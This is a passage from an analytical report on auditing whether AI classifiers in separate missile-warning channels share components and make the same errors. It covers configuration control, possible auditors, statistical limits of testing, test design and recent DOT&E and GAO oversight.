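| Two simulators built from one intelligence estimate | Misses it | Misses it | Shows it only if the record goes back to the estimate |

In the invented example, the test would probably detect the shared base model but miss the shared simulator, which was the more worrying of the two. If the channels passed, that would be good evidence that they were not derived from a common model, but very little evidence that they would not make errors together.

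The test would still be useful when two suppliers report no connection but their models make almost identical mistakes, as the Google and Writer models did. An auditor with both sets of weights could check whether one was derived from the other. Contractors may be reluctant to hand over weights, but they could run an approved test in a secure facility and release only the result.

### Who approves changes to the warning system

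An inventory becomes outdated as soon as a supplier replaces a model, so someone has to update it whenever the system changes. These updates are part of *configuration control*, the process for reviewing and recording changes.

Strategic Command already had such a process in 2011. According to Hayes, its instruction made a Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office responsible for the system's compliance with higher-level orders. It called for "strict control" of the architecture and operating procedures through operations review boards and configuration control boards. The command also certified data from the infrared satellites for use in both theatre and strategic warning. Hayes sees this as a centralised arrangement to prevent uncoordinated changes from undermining the mission.

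The US Air Force's *AFI13-550* (2019) also introduced a more centralised structure for managing the service's part of nuclear command, control and communications, including architecture and configuration management. The Space Force has since taken over operating the warning sensors.

These boards would be a natural place to keep a dependency register, but ordinary configuration control has a different purpose, which is to make sure that a change works, fits the rest of the system and has approval. It can even make channels less independent. If a board approves one well-tested routine for converting coordinates and tells every contractor to use it, the configuration becomes easier to manage, but any mistake in the routine will reach every channel.

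Suppose two contractors use different simulators in January, but in June the radar contractor's data supplier switches to the simulator that the infrared contractor already uses. A board that looks only at the radar tool would see a routine upgrade, perhaps with better test results. To catch the problem, the board would have to ask which other channels already depend on the new simulator. Hayes does not describe such a question in the 2011 procedures, though much of the instruction remains secret and it predates the AI tools now under discussion.

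The choice of performance measures could also weaken independence. The instruction's ten measures for theatre warning are all redacted, but Hayes associates them with criteria such as message delay and the time needed for confirmation by two kinds of sensor. If managers judge contractors mainly on how quickly the second sensor confirms the first, contractors have a reason to share data and software between the two.

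### Who could see the whole system

The auditor would need access to several rival companies' records, and possibly to infrared data, radar data and intelligence at different levels of classification. A contractor can trace its own suppliers but normally can't inspect a competitor's. An official cleared for only one program could approve an accurate and complete inventory of that program without knowing that another program used the same simulator.

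Strategic Command is probably best placed to do this work day to day, since its boards already covered both theatre and strategic warning. But the 2011 instruction also gave the Functional Manager's Office the task of arguing for new warning capabilities, so the same office could end up judging the independence of a system it had asked for. A separate team within the command would help, though its members would still answer to the same commander.

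The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, is more detached from the programs it examines. Hayes cites a 2016 report on the infrared satellites from the office's website. But testers usually check whether a system meets its requirements, so two tools that shared a simulator could each pass unless a requirement covered independence between channels.

GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, has examined missile warning for decades. Its 1981 report identified the missing software checks on NORAD's outgoing messages, which shows that GAO can find technical weaknesses as well as cost and schedule problems. Periodic GAO investigations could check that the register exists and that a sample of its entries is correct, but they could not review every model update.

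Congress could also investigate directly, as Senators Hart and Goldwater did in 1980. More importantly, it could write a disclosure requirement into law. Few members or staff would have the time and expertise to trace which models and data a model was built from, so Congress would need GAO or another technical body to do it.

An outside body would be the most independent of the command and its contractors. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wrote the 1994 method for the NRC, and nuclear weapons laboratories like it have staff who are used to classified work. But these laboratories also work with OpenAI and Anthropic, so an audit team would have to disclose any connection with the developers whose models it examined.

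The register would need protection because an enemy could use it to find which simulator, base model or update service to corrupt to mislead the most channels at once. Contractors could submit their records separately to a small cleared team, which would tell program managers only about the overlaps that affected them. This would also protect commercial secrets, but it would concentrate a great deal of sensitive information in one place.

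The NRC's diversity rules apply to civilian reactors and other facilities it licenses, not to military warning systems. The American commitments on AI and nuclear weapons described earlier cover human involvement, weapons and orders, but don't require anyone to disclose a shared base model or training set. A contract could still require that disclosure, along with notice whenever the model or the data changed.

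Requiring disclosure is easier to justify than requiring different models, because the latter might push contractors towards weaker models and could increase joint errors where data are scarce. If contractors had to disclose what they used and explain why a shared component was acceptable, the warning command could decide case by case. It would need the power to reject a poor explanation, as the NRC can when it reviews a licence application.

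## Auditing independence by testing for joint errors

An inventory of shared components shows where two channels might go wrong together. To find out whether they do, an auditor can give both channels the same events and count how often both are wrong. A modest number of events can reveal a strong correlation, but no practical amount of testing can prove that joint errors are as rare as missile warning requires.

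### How little a clean record proves

If two channels classify n harmless events and never give a false alarm on the same one, an auditor can be 95% confident that their joint false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. This is because, at a joint rate of p, the chance of seeing no joint false alarms in n events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To rule out a joint rate above one in a million at that confidence level, the auditor therefore needs about 3 million events without a joint false alarm.

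The table shows how long that would take in ordinary operation at the 1979 rate of 78 possible-threat conferences a year and at the 10,000 harmless events a year assumed in earlier examples.

| Joint rate to rule out | Events needed without a joint false alarm | Years at 78 a year | Years at 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 38 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,800 | 30 |
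| 1 in a million | 3 million | 38,000 | 300 |

These figures also assume that the events are a fair sample of what the system will face and that neither channel changes in the meantime, but warning software is unlikely to stay the same for 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argue that for very reliable software, experiments can refute independence but never establish it. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If a shared weakness makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicts, there is about a 92% chance that a century of testing will show no joint failure. The testers might then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

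Their main concern was software that must fail less than once in 10 million hours. They would class a rate of one joint false alarm a century, or about one in a million hours, as only moderate reliability. Missile warning may therefore need less reliability than an airliner's flight controls, but operating experience still cannot demonstrate that lower level.

Testing faster than real time helps with part of the problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet a typical aviation requirement. A system that receives one input a day and can process each test input in a tenth of a second would need about 1.3 years. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input and that somebody also has to check the answers. Still, a warning classifier that took one second per event could process 3 million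 events in 35 days.

Finding 3 million different events is the harder problem. An auditor could reach that number by making 6,000 variations of each of 500 recordings, but the result would apply only to those 500 kinds of event, and the test would miss any other kind that causes errors in both channels.

### Adding other evidence to the tests

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. They asked what somebody with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The answer is

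chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After ten years without a joint error, there is therefore a 50% chance of another ten years without one, and a 25% chance of another 30. Greater confidence has to come from something other than this record.

A contractor's track record adds only limited confidence that its next pair of channels will be independent. If we start with no opinion about a method and it succeeds in all n earlier projects, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After three successful pairs, that chance would be 80%, but only if someone had managed to show that all three pairs were independent. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining a good track record with a long test without failures would raise confidence, but not dramatically.

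Suppose an auditor finds that two tools share a simulator and judges that there is a 10% chance it contains a fault that makes both err on one event in 10,000. If the tools then classify 10,000 representative events without a joint error, the chance of such a fault drops to about 4%. If the suspected fault would cause a joint error on only one event in a million, the same result lowers the chance only to 9.9%. Testing can therefore remove a suspicion of frequent joint errors while barely changing the estimated chance of a fault that causes rare ones.

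A later Bayesian method gets further when one channel is so simple that it might contain no fault at all. Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. Either B contains a fault or it doesn't, whichever event comes next. So if both probabilities are known,

joint failure rate ≤ P(A fails on an event) × P(B contains a fault)

If channel A gives a false alarm on one event in 1,000, and there is a 1% chance that channel B contains any relevant fault, the joint false-alarm rate is at most one in 100,000. A few thousand test events can give a rough estimate of A's rate, and inspection or mathematical proof can provide much of the evidence about B. Both probabilities are estimates, however, and the argument weakens if the same doubt affects both, for example because one team checked both channels against the same mistaken requirements.

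This method might suit a short program that compares each outgoing warning message with the sensor data. It can't be used when both channels are trained classifiers, because even their developers expect them to make some errors. Littlewood and Strigini were also cautious about proof, because it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong about the world. In 1993 they knew of no real problem simple enough for proof to give practically complete assurance.

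Engineers use statistical testing despite these limits. The safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for software at the most demanding safety level, but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

### Estimating a correlation from hard cases

Errors on ordinary events are so rare that an auditor has to choose events likely to cause them. Suppose an infrared tool and a radar tool each misclassify 50 of 1,000 hard cases.

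| | Radar tool wrong | Radar tool right |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared tool wrong | 12 | 38 |
| Infrared tool right | 38 | 912 |

If the errors were independent, the tools would be expected to share 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 of them. They share 12, so the error correlation is

r = (0.012 − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.2

Independent tools with these error rates would share 12 or more errors in only about one test in 500,000. The size of the correlation is much less certain than its existence, because the estimate is based on only 12 shared errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

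A result that suggested independence would be weaker evidence. If the tools had shared two errors, slightly fewer than independence predicts, the true correlation could still be about 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 would raise the expected number of shared errors only from 2.5 to 3, and the auditor would need roughly 60,000 hard cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Yet in the earlier examples, a correlation that small cut the probability of attack after two alarms from 49% to 8%.

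The mix of cases can also produce a correlation by itself, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are rocket stages returning to land, and each tool gets 34 of these wrong and 16 of the other 900. Even if the errors are independent within each group, the tools should share 11.6 errors on the returning stages and 0.3 on the rest, for a total of about 12, the number observed.

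This correlation is real in one sense, because a commander who doesn't know what kind of event set off the alarms will see the tools err together. But its size depends on which cases the auditor chooses. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases were returning stages and the tools behaved as before, the correlation would be about 0.05. An auditor should therefore never put a figure from a set of hard cases directly into the formula for joint false alarms in ordinary operation.

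Pooling different kinds of cases can also hide a shared weakness. Suppose the infrared tool gets 47 cases of solar glare wrong, the radar tool gets 47 cases of orbital debris wrong, and both get the same three returning rocket stages wrong. Across all cases, three shared errors is about as many as we would expect by chance, even though the tools' errors on returning stages coincide completely.

The auditor should therefore calculate the expected number of shared errors within each type of event and compare it with the number observed. Nogueira and colleagues made a similar comparison problem by problem for AI-written code. Dividing the cases this way makes the counts small. If the 1,000 cases are divided into ten equal types, the expected number of shared errors under independence is only a quarter of an error per type. Two or three shared errors of one type are therefore a reason to investigate,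 but too few to measure how dependent the tools are. Engineers can then trace those errors back through the inventory to see whether the tools learned them from the same source.

### Five ways to choose the events

An auditor can replay the sensor data from past false alarms through both tools. The data include real noise, gaps and odd timing, which simulators often leave out. Replay would show whether the tools share a weakness with each other or with the system they replaced. But an archive of false alarms contains only events that triggered an older system, so it would not reveal a weakness that the older system didn't have. Adding data from a random sample of ordinary days would help find such weaknesses. The auditor also needs infrared and radar recordings of the same event, and must check that neither developer used them in training. Recordings from the retired Defense Support Program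 satellites may not resemble what the newer sensors would have measured.

**Simulated attacks.** Testing for missed attacks has to rely mostly on simulation, with a few real test launches. Simulation can cover thousands of combinations, such as low trajectories with jamming or a large raid while one satellite is out of service. It would reveal which of these combinations both tools miss, but not whether they would both miss an attack that nobody thought to simulate or that the simulator models incorrectly.

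To see how both tools handle unfamiliar events, developers can retrain them without one type of event and then test them on it. If returning rocket stages are left out, for example, both tools might classify them as warheads, or one might flag them as unfamiliar. Repeating this for 20 types of event would show whether the tools tend to make the same mistake, which is probably the best available evidence about events that really are new. However, the retrained tools differ slightly from the ones in service, a base model may already have learned from the missing type, and testers can leave out only types they know about.

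Testers can plant the same fault in copies of both channels, such as a clock that runs two seconds slow or a wrong burn time in the shared simulator, and see whether it reaches both verdicts and whether the crew notices. This method tests the safeguards around the tools, including the raw sensor displays, more than the tools themselves. It can't estimate how many natural faults the channels share, because planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones or may affect different events. In the experiment that Littlewood and Miller analysed, planted errors produced a negative correlation. Testers must also isolate the copies from the live system, because test data can enter live warning displays, as it did at NORAD in November 1979.

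In parallel running, a new tool processes live data beside the old one for a year or two, with no power to raise or cancel an alarm. The auditor sees the real mix of events and can learn how often the tools disagree and whether either gets worse as conditions change. Parallel running provides almost no evidence about how the tools would respond to an attack. If a year brings 10,000 harmless events and no joint false alarm, the auditor can rule out only joint false-alarm rates above 300 per million events.

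Parallel running can also miss the joint errors it is meant to find. Engineers naturally investigate events on which the two tools disagree, but when both tools make the same mistake, they agree, so the error goes unnoticed unless someone also checks the agreements. Investigators should therefore examine a random sample of agreements, including events that neither tool flagged, using evidence that neither tool received. Crews should also record their own judgments before they see the new tool's output.

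### When the test simulator repeats the training simulator's mistake

A simulated test can be circular. Suppose testers generate 10,000 test launches with the faulty simulator from the inventory example, which cuts off a missile's motor too early. Both tools learned from that simulator and detect every launch. By the 3/n rule, their joint miss rate is below 0.03%, which is correct for the simulated missile, but both tools might still miss the real one every time.

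If the simulator uses the wrong burn time for a missile, a bigger test would only tighten the limit on joint errors for that incorrectly simulated missile. A second simulator would not help either if its developers used the same estimate. The best check is to compare the simulator with measurements of real flights that nobody used to build or adjust it. Where there are few flights, testers can try a range of values for each doubtful assumption. If intelligence puts the burn time at 180 seconds, give or take 20, the test should include missiles that burn for 160 and 200 seconds. A separate group of analysts could also write the descriptions of the test missiles without seeing those used in training.

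The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has faced a related problem with other sensors. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that it is not feasible to test every combat scenario live, and that testers must continually check simulations against physical tests. In a 2024 assessment of a new Army air-defence radar, the office decided that the simulation's approval was not valid for that test, so the assessment gave no insight into how well the radar would work against tactical ballistic missiles.

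*DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the office had already warned of gaps in the simulations used to assess missile defences. The office said the Missile Defense Agency had struggled to keep pace with more sophisticated missiles, electronic warfare and countermeasures. That warning concerned interceptors, but an outdated model of a missile would cause the same problem in a test of warning software.

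### Testing again after every update

A record without joint errors is evidence only about the software versions that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, with no limit on how much worse the program becomes, and that running the program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the fix. Such long runs are difficult to reconcile with frequent updates. SciTec, which writes processing software for the infrared satellites' ground system, says it can now "continuously deliver enhancements into the operational system".

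Retraining a classifier can change its answers to events unrelated to the reason for the update, so testers should repeat the whole joint test, including for unchanged channels. Suppose an update to the radar tool in the earlier example cuts its errors from 50 to 40, but the errors it shares with the infrared tool rise from 12 to 20. Testing the radar tool alone would show only that it made 20% fewer errors, while the joint test would also show that the correlation between the two tools' errors had doubled to about 0.4.

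Using the same cases before and after an update makes the comparison much more sensitive, because testers can see which answers changed. But if developers see the cases, they can tune their tools to pass. Testers would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, which would use up a limited supply of recordings.

Finding and fixing shared errors also becomes less productive over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. An auditor who has found the obvious shared faults can expect the remaining ones to take much longer to find.

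### What official testers have reported since 2025

Neither DOT&E nor GAO is known to have published a joint error rate for two missile-warning channels. DOT&E's latest annual report has entries on four Space Force programs, including the transportable ground stations for the infrared satellites, but no separate entry on FORGE, which processes the satellites' data. DOT&E rates each system's effectiveness, suitability and survivability, and none of these ratings measures shared errors.

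The Space Force's announcement that it had accepted FORGE's new processing software is no more specific. It includes a Space Systems Command quote from an officer who said the software would give operators "more accuracy", but it gives no error rates.

GAO examined the planned low-orbit warning satellites in January 2026 and urged the Space Development Agency to be more realistic and open about the risks to its schedule. GAO's related article, *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver*, criticised the Pentagon for relying on contractors' assessments of some technology, because those assessments sometimes left out further modifications and tests. News Times' *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects* (2026) describes concerns in an unreleased Space Force report that partly led the agency to pause launches in 2025. These problems in building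 one set of satellites don't show whether its software shares errors with the radars, but a program still short of ordinary testing is unlikely to have much time for joint tests.

The test office also has fewer people to do this work. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that a reorganisation in May 2025 cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* found that the change had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list.

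Space-based missile warning may have lost some of that oversight. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* reports that members of Congress complained in October 2025 that the Pentagon had removed Enterprise Space-Based Missile Warning from DOT&E's oversight list. DOT&E says its review that year merged some entries and dropped others, so it is unclear whether the office stopped overseeing all of the work or now oversees it under another name.

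Even when the office reviews a system, the tests may be inadequate. In its latest report, it judged testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations and listed poor simulations and insufficient data among the reasons for the shortfalls. Requiring tests for joint errors would add to the work of an office that already has trouble getting enough data on single systems.

### What outsiders could check

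Some results would have to stay secret. An enemy could use a list of missiles that both tools miss to choose its attack, and even a joint miss rate for each broad type of missile might reveal too much. Results on false alarms are less sensitive, although an enemy might want to cause one. The warning command could publish the number of harmless test events, the number of errors each tool made, the number they shared and the confidence interval, without describing the events. It could also disclose whether the testers used a different simulator from the developers, and whether they repeated the joint test after the last update.

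Partial release has precedents. DOT&E summarises classified assessments in its public annual report. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Space Force's Implementation of Software Assurance* (2024) examined how the office responsible for the next generation of infrared warning satellites checked the satellites' software for vulnerabilities. The full report was restricted to government agencies and their contractors, but a redacted version is public.

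Published totals would be more convincing if outsiders could check how the testers obtained them. Statisticians with security clearances could choose some of the secret cases themselves and recalculate the results. Researchers without clearances could test the method on public data, such as satellite detections of fires and weather-radar recordings of the same places.

Before a test begins, the command could also publish a cryptographic hash of its test plan, which would reveal nothing about the plan itself. The plan would specify the types of event to be tested and the number of shared errors that would count as a failure. After the test, a cleared inspector could recompute the hash from the plan and confirm that nobody had removed a difficult type of event or changed the failure threshold after seeing the results.
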